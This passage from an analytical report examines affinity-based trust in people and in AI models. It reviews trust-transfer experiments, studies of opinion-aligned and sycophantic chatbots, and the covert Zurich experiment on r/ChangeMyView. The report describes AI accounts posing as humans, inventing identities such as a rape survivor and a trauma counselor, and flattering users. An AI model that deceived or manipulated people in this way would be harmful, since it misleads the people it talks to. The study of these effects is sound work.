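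About 78 percent of participants chose A with a partner from their own group, compared with 71 percent when they didn't know the partner's group and 66 percent when the partner came from the other group. The shares who expected their partner to choose A were similar, at 81, 71 and 67 percent respectively. Participants who expected more cooperation from their own group than from the other were much more likely to favor their own group. However, Imagawa and colleagues asked for the predictions after the decisions, so some participants may have adjusted their predictions to justify their choices.

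*Beyond Reciprocity* reports three experiments that suggest expectations of repayment don't fully explain why people trust their own group more. Participants decided whether to trust someone who might or might not repay them. They learned exactly how often people from each group had repaid trust, and the rate was the same for both groups. Participants still preferred to trust their own group. The preference was stronger when they believed the other person knew about the shared membership, even though this no longer affected their chance of repayment. Mutual knowledge may therefore make cooperation feel more meaningful as well as safer, which weakens the inference from Foddy and colleagues' result.

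People may also help fellow group members mainly to look good within the group. If so, they should favor them more when others are watching. Everett, Faber and Crockett tested this in two studies, one about helping someone gain and the other about helping someone avoid a loss. People were more generous in public and more generous to their own group, but they did not favor their group more in public than in private.

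The evidence suggests that people trust fellow group members partly because they expect fair treatment and partly because they value trusting them for its own sake. The difference matters for fraud, because someone who expects fair treatment can learn from evidence that the expectation was wrong, while someone who values the trust itself may keep trusting despite that evidence. The *Beyond Reciprocity* experiments do not show how much people would give up to trust their own group, because the two groups were equally reliable and participants lost nothing by favoring their own.

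### Consulting political allies about shapes

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested trust transfer in the laboratory. After participants had the chance to learn who was good at a task involving geometric shapes, the experiment tested whether they would seek advice about the shapes from those who shared their politics.

Participants, American adults recruited online, judged whether each of a series of colored shapes was a "blap", a made-up category. No rule defined a blap, so participants could not improve with practice and were right about half the time. They also said whether they agreed with political statements, such as one about lowering the voting age. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four "sources", represented by animal pictures. On the shape questions, they then learned whether they and the source had been right.

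Participants believed the sources were earlier participants, but all four were computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. Within each pair, one source classified 80 percent of shapes correctly and the other 50 percent, no better than chance. A source's political agreement with the participant therefore gave no information about how accurately it classified shapes.

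Participants then rated each source's competence at the shape task and began a second stage with 120 new shapes. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could change their own. They expected a bonus based on their performance, so they had a financial reason to consult the more accurate source.

Of the 154 people who began the first experiment, only the 97 who passed a test of whether they had noticed which sources resembled them went on to the second stage. Marks and colleagues then repeated the experiment with small changes, and 101 of 186 people passed. The table gives the first experiment's result, then the second's. Each source was available in half of the choices, so a participant with no preference would have chosen each one 25 percent of the time.

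| Source | Rated competence, out of 100 | Share of choices | Answers changed when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 75; 72 | 33%; 33% | 62%; 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 69; 67 | 30%; 27% | 57%; 45% |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 63; 62 | 24%; 23% | 58%; 52% |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 56; 58 | 13%; 18% | 42%; 41% |

In both experiments, participants rated a politically similar source that was guessing as more competent than a dissimilar source that was right 80 percent of the time. They also consulted similar sources more often. This is the clearest laboratory evidence that people transfer trust from one topic to an unrelated one.

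On average across the figures in the table, political similarity raised competence ratings by about 12 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second, roughly twice as much as actual accuracy did. It had a smaller effect on participants' answers. When a source disagreed with them, participants responded more to its accuracy, which raised the rate at which they changed their answers by about 10 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, compared with about 10 and 5 for similarity. Once participants had chosen to consult the dissimilar expert, it influenced them at least as much as the like-minded guesser did.

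The figures for changed answers leave out some of the people most affected by similarity. The main comparison included only participants who had consulted every source at least once (70 people in the first experiment and 75 in the second), so it excluded anyone who had avoided a dissimilar source altogether. Those people could not benefit from that source's accuracy.

In the first experiment, participants consulted the like-minded guesser significantly more often than the dissimilar expert. In the second, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that similarity weakens people's preference for an expert is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reverses the preference.

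Marks and colleagues attribute the influence of similar sources to a mistaken belief about competence. In both experiments, once they controlled for the competence ratings, political similarity no longer predicted whether participants changed their answers. This fits the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. But the researchers did not vary perceived competence independently, so their analysis cannot rule out that participants gave some sources high competence ratings simply because they liked them.

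The participants may also have had trouble keeping track of how accurate each source was. Each source answered 20 shape questions in the first stage. A source that was 80 percent accurate would get about 16 right, and that score is 47 times as likely from such a source as from one that was guessing. Anyone who kept a tally could therefore have identified the experts. But the shape questions alternated with political ones, and each source's answer appeared for only a second. Participants who lost count may have relied on political agreement instead.

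People targeted by affinity fraud have less opportunity to learn whether a source is reliable than participants in the blap task did. In the first stage of the task, participants learned after every shape whether the source had been right, whereas members of Wincapita saw payments that made a failing scheme look successful.

### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Judging advisers by agreement is sometimes sensible. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If one is right with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

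P(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A person who is right 70 percent of the time will agree on 66 percent of questions with an adviser who is 90 percent accurate, but on only 50 percent with an adviser who guesses. That person can therefore learn something about an adviser's ability without seeing the correct answers.

The method fails for someone who is guessing, as the blap players were. When *a* is 0.5, the probability of agreement is 0.5 whatever the adviser's ability. The method also fails when people share the same mistakes. Two members of a community who have heard the same false rumor will agree about it, but their agreement is not evidence that it is true. An adviser who repeats the other person's opinions will agree every time and provide no information.

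People also seem to rely on agreement even when they have better evidence. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants judged financial assets, saw someone else's judgments and then learned the result. Participants gave the other person considerable credit for correct judgments they had agreed with, and almost none for those they had disagreed with. Yet, as *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* points out, advice helps most when it is accurate and differs from what a person already thinks.

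### Whether agreement adds trust or disagreement removes it

Marks and colleagues compared sources that usually agreed with the participant and sources that usually disagreed, but included no source whose politics were unknown. The results therefore don't show whether participants gave extra trust to allies, or treated allies normally and distrusted opponents.

Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found evidence that people distrust sources they disagree with. He added statements about social policy to messages about economic policy. People who disagreed with the social policy became more likely to reject the economic content, but those who agreed with the social policy did not become more likely to accept it.

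The cooperation experiments had different results. Balliet and colleagues concluded that the in-group effect came from people treating fellow members better rather than treating outsiders worse. Imagawa and colleagues found both effects. Their participants also cooperated less with outsiders than with unclassified partners, but the researchers had not predicted this and warn that it may be due to chance. These findings are compatible if sharing a group leads people to expect fair treatment but makes them little more likely to accept a political argument. Even so, an experiment that compares only allies and opponents is likely to exaggerate how much an adviser gains by seeming similar.

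### Involvement, stakes and expertise

People rely less on their feelings about a speaker when the subject matters to them. Chaiken (1980) varied how likable a speaker was, how many arguments the speaker gave and how much the topic concerned the listener. In one experiment, listeners with little at stake changed their opinions more after one argument from a likable speaker than after five from an unlikable one. Listeners with more at stake showed the reverse pattern, though only slightly. Similarity is distinct from likability but often works by making people likable.

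A promoter's background may influence people choosing investments even though they have a great deal to lose. In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) paid people to judge whether nonpolitical news headlines were accurate and showed them advice from members of both parties. Democratic participants responded less to accurate advice from Republicans than to accurate advice from Democrats. A larger payment did not reduce this bias, as it should have if participants had been knowingly sacrificing accuracy out of party loyalty. Participants wrongly believed that members of their own party were better at the task.

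Chaiken's listeners could examine the arguments, while Zhang and Rand's participants had to decide whose judgment to rely on. Caring about the outcome encourages people to think harder, but it doesn't correct a false belief about who is competent. An investor in a scheme whose workings are secret is closer to the position of Zhang and Rand's participants, because the investor can examine little except the people recommending it.

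### Actual and perceived similarity

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants that they resembled someone, or made the resemblance obvious. Outside the laboratory, people have to notice it for themselves. *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?* (Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, 2008), a meta-analysis of 313 studies, compared the effects of actual and perceived similarity. Actual similarity was strongly associated with liking when participants only read about another person. The association was weaker once people had met, and was not significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted liking in all three situations.

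This might mean that an adviser only needs to seem similar to the person they advise. But the cause may also run the other way, because people may assume that someone they like resembles them. Correlations in existing relationships cannot show which way the cause runs. Experiments that assign a false similarity, as Burger and colleagues did with their coincidences, avoid this problem, but they usually involve strangers and last less than an hour.

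Researchers also disagree about why similarity leads to liking. A later meta-analysis of 240 laboratory studies, *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013), compared two explanations. The older one, from the psychologist Donn Byrne, is that agreement is rewarding in itself, because it confirms a person's view of the world. The alternative is that people treat shared attitudes as information about someone's other qualities. Marks and colleagues' competence ratings fit the second explanation better. The second explanation also suggests a remedy, since clear evidence about those qualities should reduce the effect of similarity.

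### Homophily limits what people can learn

People often have little chance to collect such evidence. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook's review of homophily found that families, workplaces and neighborhoods bring similar people together before they choose their friends, and that relationships between people who differ tend to end sooner. Part of this sorting has nothing to do with trust, so people's taking advice from others like themselves does not show that they prefer such advice.

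The sorting could still make mistaken trust last longer. Marks and colleagues showed every participant equal numbers of answers from similar and dissimilar sources, and many still misjudged who was accurate. Someone who rarely hears from people with different politics or a different religion has fewer chances to discover when those people are right.

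## An experiment with assistants that share the user's opinions

In the blap experiments, participants took advice from computer programs but believed it came from other people. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) tested whether shared opinions also matter when people know they are talking to a chatbot. A representative sample of 1,000 UK adults discussed a contested question with an assistant that ran on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. Participants trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinion more when it disagreed with them.

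### How the experiment worked

Each participant first answered questions about their personality and rated their agreement with four statements about one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich, spending on space exploration or limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. The researchers averaged the four ratings into a score from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favor).

The software then randomly assigned the assistant a position for or against, regardless of the participant's opinion, and an extroverted or introverted manner. Written instructions specified which side the model should take and listed traits and habits of speech for it to adopt. Of the participants who had an opinion, 447 met an assistant that shared it and 428 met one that opposed it. Participants could leave the conversation after three minutes, and the software ended it after five. Most conversations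 lasted about six turns.

Afterwards, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 on several short scales. The trust scale included "I can trust the chatbot", and the persuasiveness scale included "The chatbot is convincing". To measure persuasion, the researchers asked participants again for their views on the same four statements and compared the two sets of answers.

The model followed its instructions well. When the researchers gave it the personality questionnaire, the extroverted version scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion and the introverted version scored 1.27. They also ran 50 simulated conversations, and another AI model correctly identified the assistant's position in all 50 and its manner in 47.

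### Agreement raised trust

Eder and colleagues used regression, which fits an equation that predicts one quantity from others. Their equation for trust was

trust = 3.37 + 0.06*C* + 0.29*P* − 0.53*CP*,

where *P* is the participant's opinion before the conversation, from −2 to +2, and *C* is 1 if the assistant argued against the proposal and 0 if it argued in favor. With an assistant in favor, each extra point of support for the proposal raised predicted trust by 0.29. With an assistant against, each extra point lowered it by 0.24, because the last term then outweighs the one before it.

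The table shows the results of this equation, and of the corresponding ones for persuasiveness and opinion, for participants who began one point above or below neutral. The last column is in the same units as the opinion score.

| Participant's opinion | Assistant's position | Trust (1–5) | Rated persuasiveness (1–5) | Movement toward the assistant's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | In favor | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.00 |
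| In favor | Against | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| Against | Against | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| Against | In favor | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.38 |

Participants trusted the assistant about half a point more when it shared their opinion, and they also rated it as more competent and warmer. Because participants were randomly assigned to an agreeing assistant or not, the difference can't be due to trusting people seeking out agreement. But the equation explains only about 5 percent of the variation in trust, so most of the differences between participants had other causes.

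Some of the extra trust may be reasonable. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure of a claim and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be reliable (right 90 percent of the time) or guessing (right half the time). A reliable assistant would agree with this person 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a guessing one 50 percent of the time. If the assistant agrees, the person should raise the probability that it is reliable from 50 to 60 percent. If it disagrees, they should lower it to 34 percent. This reasoning is less convincing for questions of value, such as whether quotas are fair, where there may be no agreed way to tell who is right.

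The conversations also differed in tone. In a sample that Eder and colleagues published, the agreeing assistant responds to the user's remarks with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!", while the opposing assistant objects to nearly every remark. Participants may therefore have favored the agreeing assistant for its pleasant tone as well as for sharing their opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that people trusted both the ability and the integrity of a sycophantic model more.

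There was no assistant without an opinion. As in the blap experiments, it is therefore unclear whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it.

### Whether disagreement persuaded more

On average, participants moved about 0.2 points toward whatever position the assistant took, but those who had disagreed with it moved much further. Eder and colleagues doubt that this is because people who already agreed had no room to move, since only 3 percent of participants had reached the end of the scale. They suggest that AI models may be unusually persuasive when they disagree with someone.

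Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. Answers to four questions depend partly on chance, so people who first score far from neutral tend to score slightly closer to it the second time, even if nothing happens in between. That change moves them toward the position of an assistant that disagrees with them and away from the position of one that agrees.

Suppose every assistant shifts people by 0.20 points toward its position, and people who start one point from neutral drift back toward neutral by 0.15. The agreeing assistant will appear to move them by 0.05 points and the opposing one by 0.35, which are the averages in the table. If the drift was larger than 0.15, the agreeing assistant was more persuasive than the opposing one.

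The drift may have been small, since participants answered again within minutes and could remember what they had said. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without talking to an assistant, so it could not measure the drift. The study is therefore strong evidence that agreement raises trust and weaker evidence that disagreement persuades more.

The ratings of persuasiveness cannot settle the matter, because people tend to find an argument convincing when they already accept its conclusion.

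Other experiments have found a similar gap between what people think of an assistant and how much it changes their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK said whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud for about ten minutes with an assistant that took one side, the other or neither, while a control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. Both assistants that took a side moved opinions toward it. Another AI model judged that the assistant had nearly always reinforced the user's opinion while avoiding any real challenge. This sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how much they changed their minds, though there were few conversations without it for comparison.

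In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" assistant lower for respect than a standard assistant or two sycophantic ones. Yet compared with the standard assistant, it shifted their views further toward disagreement with the statement they were discussing.

Agreement can still strengthen a user's opinion. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment in which American voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Voters whose candidate it supported became firmer in their preference. When it supported the other candidate, Trump supporters shifted almost four points toward Harris, and Harris supporters shifted more than two points toward Trump. Frantzi and colleagues also cite research in which shared values made an opinionated AI model more persuasive, while opposing values sometimes moved people away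 from the model's view. The findings on persuasion therefore conflict, though those on ratings mostly agree.

### Matching the user's personality

Researchers studied similarity between people and computers long before chatbots could argue. In 2000, Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee played computer-generated voices to volunteers and found that extroverts preferred an extroverted voice. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes the mixed results that followed. Isbister and Nass found that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Spagnolli and colleagues found no significant benefit from matching a text-based health assistant to its user.

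Eder and colleagues' results also contradict the idea that people prefer an assistant with their own personality. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted assistant equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. The researchers suggest that introverts may find it tiring to keep a conversation going when the assistant is reserved too. People may also have become used to outgoing assistants. The assistant's manner made no difference to measured persuasion, which averaged 0.20 points for both versions.

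Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, reached a more favorable conclusion about similarity. In each of three experiments, they recruited 100 people to chat with two versions of a language model. Participants then answered six questions about affiliation, such as whether they had enjoyed the conversation and felt the chatbot understood them.

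In the first experiment, one version imitated an anxious person and the other a calm one. Participants generally preferred the calm version. More anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version than less anxious participants did, so similarity reduced the anxious version's disadvantage. In the second experiment, extroverts felt closer to an extroverted chatbot than introverts did, but introverts showed no special affinity for an introverted one. Eder and colleagues also found no such preference among introverts.

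The third experiment tested similarity most directly. The researchers measured each participant's "Big Five" traits, a standard set of personality dimensions that includes extroversion and agreeableness. They had one chatbot imitate the participant's profile and another imitate its exact opposite. Sixty-four percent of participants felt closer to the chatbot that resembled them, and the average difference was 0.57 standard deviations.

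Most people would prefer a friendly chatbot to a hostile one, though, and that may explain much of the result. Agreeable participants had to choose between a pleasant copy of themselves and an unpleasant opposite. The copies sent more positive messages than the opposites, and agreeable participants preferred their copies most strongly. To separate the effects of similarity and friendliness, researchers would need to know whether disagreeable people also prefer a disagreeable chatbot.

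Castiello and colleagues measured affiliation and the tone of participants' messages, but not participants' trust in the chatbot's advice or whether their opinions changed. OneReach.ai, which makes conversational AI software, supplied the tools for the study through an academic fellowship, according to Springer Nature Communities' *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*.

Rahman and Desai's own experiment ran into a related problem. They had 150 people plan a day trip with a chatbot whose five personality traits were all low, all medium or all high. They scored how well each chatbot matched its user as

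match = 1 − *d*/√80,

where *d* is the distance between the two personalities. Each trait runs from 1 to 5, so the greatest possible distance is √(5 × 4²), or √80. People with a closer match trusted the chatbot more, with a correlation of 0.29.

But a chatbot at the midpoint of every scale can differ from a user by at most 2 points per trait, so its match score cannot fall below 0.5. The medium chatbot matched its users best. It also received the highest ratings, perhaps because people dislike extreme personalities. After accounting for which chatbot each person had used, the researchers found that the match explained only another 2.5 percent of the variation in trust.

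### Why agreement on one topic cannot test trust transfer

In Eder and colleagues' experiment, the assistant expressed an opinion on a topic and tried to persuade the participant about the same topic. In an affinity fraud, the shared belief and the persuasion concern different topics. Ephren Taylor used the faith he shared with churchgoers to get them to trust him about money, and he didn't need to change their minds about religion.

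An assistant that discusses only one topic can't use agreement in this way, because it has little left to persuade users of if it agrees with them, and no shared opinion to build on if it disagrees. The small change of opinion among people whose assistant agreed with them therefore does not show that the extra trust was harmless, since they never had to decide whether to rely on the assistant for anything else.

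A direct test would have an assistant agree or disagree with people about one subject, then give everyone the same advice about an unrelated one. The blap experiments did this with simulated people, but none of the AI experiments described here did. Some come closer than Eder and colleagues' experiment because their personal element has little or nothing to do with the advice.

### Personal references in advice about a flood barrier

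In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 participants from the UK read about a fictional city's plan to build a flood barrier, so that nobody could have an opinion on the subject in advance. Experts recommended setting money aside to cover the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

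Participants then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. One group received explanations with analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. A second group received greetings, praise and emojis, which made the assistant seem warm. A third group received both, and a fourth received neither. The researchers measured persuasion as the fall in participants' confidence in the experts.

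The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Contextualization and warmth each reduced persuasion by about 7 points when used alone. An assistant that used both was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that references to someone's job may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one. They also note that the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments.

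Trust did not explain these differences, because neither contextualization nor warmth significantly changed how competent the assistant seemed or how much emotional trust participants had in it. Participants who considered the assistant competent did lose more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it were persuaded less.

The presentation hardly affected participants' decisions. Among those who had approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they had used. An assistant can evidently have a lot of influence without resembling its user, at least over a fictional decision with no personal consequences. Since the decision had no correct answer, the experiment cannot show whether this influence was undue.

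It also tested something weaker than affinity, because the assistant mentioned the participant's background without claiming to share it and never agreed with the participant about anything. A promoter would not gain much by telling a congregation only that he knew they were Baptists.

### Personality and advice about shares

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested advice about investments, the usual subject of affinity fraud. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI assistant and rank them again. The stocks came from real market data without the companies' names, and the researchers chose ones that people could reasonably rank in any order. The assistant argued for a preset ranking, regardless of the participant's first ranking.

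For half of the participants, the assistant matched its style to their personality. Independently of this, it framed its arguments around the values and circumstances of half of the participants. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing trust transfer, because an assistant's personality has no bearing on whether its stock picks are good. The result suggests that a similar manner adds little influence, but with only 120 people on each side of the comparison, the researchers could have missed a small effect. A shared manner is also a weaker bond than a shared religion or political opinion.

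When the assistant tailored its arguments, 59 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 percent when it did not. Tailoring also moved participants toward the assistant's recommendation. They did not rate the assistant as significantly more trustworthy, likable or correct, but they noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced.

This influence may have been legitimate. Someone saving for retirement has good reason to care about an argument about retirement, and the choice between defensible investments depends partly on what the investor wants. But the same technique would also help an assistant promote a particular stock, and asking users how much they trusted the assistant would not reveal the effect.

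### A fellow health worker and a political opponent

The clearest sign that affinity can increase reliance on AI comes from a study of chatbots for ASHAs, India's community health workers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) compared chatbots that presented themselves in different ways, including as a friendly fellow ASHA and as the health department. The health workers felt more affinity with the fellow-ASHA chatbot but were more inclined to accept its answers uncritically. They liked the health department chatbot less, and its formality made them more alert to errors.

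Unlike the experiments on personality, this study used a chatbot that shared a social identity with its users, and tested whether they accepted wrong answers. But a colleague's opinion about vaccination schedules is relevant evidence, unlike a fellow churchgoer's opinion about shares. The health workers may have trusted the chatbot because it seemed to know their job, which would be more a mistaken judgment of expertise than trust transfer.

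Past accuracy can also earn an assistant trust that it later doesn't deserve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied how often an assistant answered correctly over a series of questions. Talking with the assistant persuaded people much more than being given only its answer, and also more than talking with human advisers. However, this kind of trust depends on the assistant's record of performance and doesn't require it to resemble the user.

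There is also evidence that assistants are less persuasive when they seem to belong to the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examined conversations in which ChatGPT challenged people's misconceptions about economics. Warning people that ChatGPT might be politically biased made it 28 percent less persuasive. The warning didn't address the quality of ChatGPT's arguments, so people carried their judgment of its politics over to its arguments. This fits Bonomi's finding that disagreement about one policy spills over to another.

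## AI posing as a group member in online debate and political messages

Participants in Eder and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to software, but on an internet forum, where members see only each other's account names and posts, an AI system can pass for one of them.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team that said it came from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost 4 million users. The accounts often seemed to change people's minds. Some claimed to be Black, to have survived rape or to counsel trauma victims, but the experiment can't show whether those claims made the accounts more persuasive. Its other results give little reason to think the replies persuaded people by resembling them.

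### The r/ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge that opinion. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards its writer a "delta". A delta comes closer to measuring persuasion than a rating of how convincing a speaker seemed does, because the poster publicly admits to having changed at least part of an opinion. But some posters may award one out of politeness, and the researchers did not question anyone before and after the exchange.

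The researchers, who have not made their names public, described the experiment in an abstract titled *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models were given only the title and text of the post. In the personalized condition, they were also given another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, based on the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers fine-tuned a model on earlier comments that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's writing style and unwritten norms.

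The software wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. An AI judge compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner appeared on the forum after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The researchers said one of them checked every reply for harmful content.

The bots replied to 1,061 posts. More than half of these later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 to analyze.

| Condition | Basis of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
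|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post, plus guesses about the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | Whatever they chose | 3% | 2–3% |

### Why the comparison with humans is uncertain

The bots won deltas three to six times as often as human members. The personalized replies had a higher success rate than 99 percent of regular commenters. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the AI conditions. Human members chose which posts to answer, which could make them look less persuasive than they were.

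Crowded posts may explain part of the bots' lead over human commenters. The human figure in the table counts every comment equally, so crowded posts dominate it, while the bots spread their replies across posts. Suppose one post gets 5 comments and another gets 95, all equally good, and each poster awards one delta. The success rate across all comments is 2 percent, but someone who wrote one comment on each post would have an average chance of (1/5 + 1/95)/2, or about 10.5 percent. Comparing the bots with individual members doesn't solve the problem, because most comments by individuals are also on crowded posts. The researchers found that the bots' lead did not depend on how quickly they replied, but they reported no similar check for crowding.

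The missing posts may also have skewed the results. If posters were more likely to delete discussions that had not changed their minds, the remaining posts would exaggerate the bots' success. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a success rate of 7.7 percent, about half the average for the three AI conditions in the table but still more than twice the human rate. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same comments, but the gap shows how much the success rate depends on which comments the researchers include.

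### What personal data and the forum's style added

Comparisons between the three AI conditions are more reliable, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random. Personal data raised the success rate from 16.8 to 18.0 percent, a difference of only 1.2 points. With about 160 posts in each condition, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly

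(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/160 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/160].

This gives a range from 7 points in favor of the generic replies to 9.5 points in favor of the personalized ones. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that personal data helped, but it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The model's guesses about the posters may also have been wrong, which would have made the personalization less effective.

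The community-aligned condition is more relevant to affinity, because the researchers trained its model to write like a successful member of the forum. Its replies succeeded about half as often as the generic ones, which is not what one would expect if sounding like a fellow member makes people more receptive. By the same formula, the difference is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

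The community-aligned replies may have done worse for reasons other than the forum's style. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) wrote the generic and personalized replies, while a single fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote all the community-aligned ones. The judge therefore had less variety to choose from among the community-aligned replies, and fine-tuning may have made the model's arguments worse.

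All the accounts passed as human, so the experiment also can't show how much the bots gained from hiding that they were software. Other experiments suggest that they may have gained little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), talking with an unlabeled chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.1 points for a chatbot labeled as AI. Nearly all participants who saw the label remembered it. The researchers could rule out the label changing the chatbot's influence by more than 3.7 points in either direction. However, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence.

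### Invented identities

In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the people the bots had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes the last one arguing "as a Black man" that algorithms and media companies had made the movement famous. Another bot claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how a "men vs women" narrative harmed vulnerable people.

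A false claim to be a Black man could influence readers in two ways. A Black reader might trust the supposed Black man as a member of their own group, which would be affinity-based trust. A white reader might listen to him because he seemed to know the subject from experience and to have no prejudice against the movement's supporters. The claim would deceive both readers, but the white reader would be trusting his apparent expertise and sincerity rather than responding to similarity.

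Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the bots' comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9 percent claimed a demographic, professional or experience-based identity in the first person. Almost two thirds appealed to personal experience as a reason to believe the writer. The researchers reviewed 100 of the identity labels and saw no systematic errors, but their categories seem to have been loose. One published example counts a general mention of teenagers as a reference to the other person's identity. The share of comments with invented identities is therefore approximate, though clearly substantial.

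The researchers did not randomly assign these identities, so their effect is unknown. The Decoder suggested that they belonged to the personalized condition, but the released comments are not labeled by condition or model. Comparing success rates for comments with and without an invented identity could also mislead, because a model may claim personal experience more readily in a discussion of sexual violence than in one about a television series, and people may be easier to persuade on one subject than on the other. A proper test would give posters the same argument and randomly vary whether the writer claimed to belong to their group.

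The bots' invented experiences also make it harder to compare the bots with human members. An honest member can describe only what has happened to them, while a bot can invent a relevant experience for any topic. If the invented experiences were persuasive, some of the bots' lead came from lying and would disappear if they had to tell the truth about themselves.

### Consent and the decision not to publish

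Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. In their instructions to the model that profiled posters, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The abstract says the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The university gave a different account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Its committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched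 from values-based to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

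The researchers first defended the experiment by arguing that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and advised that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public reaction, the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were therefore responsible.

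Withholding the results may discourage similar experiments, as the moderators hoped, but without a full paper or data, others can't check the success rates. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving its members. But researchers can't use a copy to find out whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

### Writing in the language of a party

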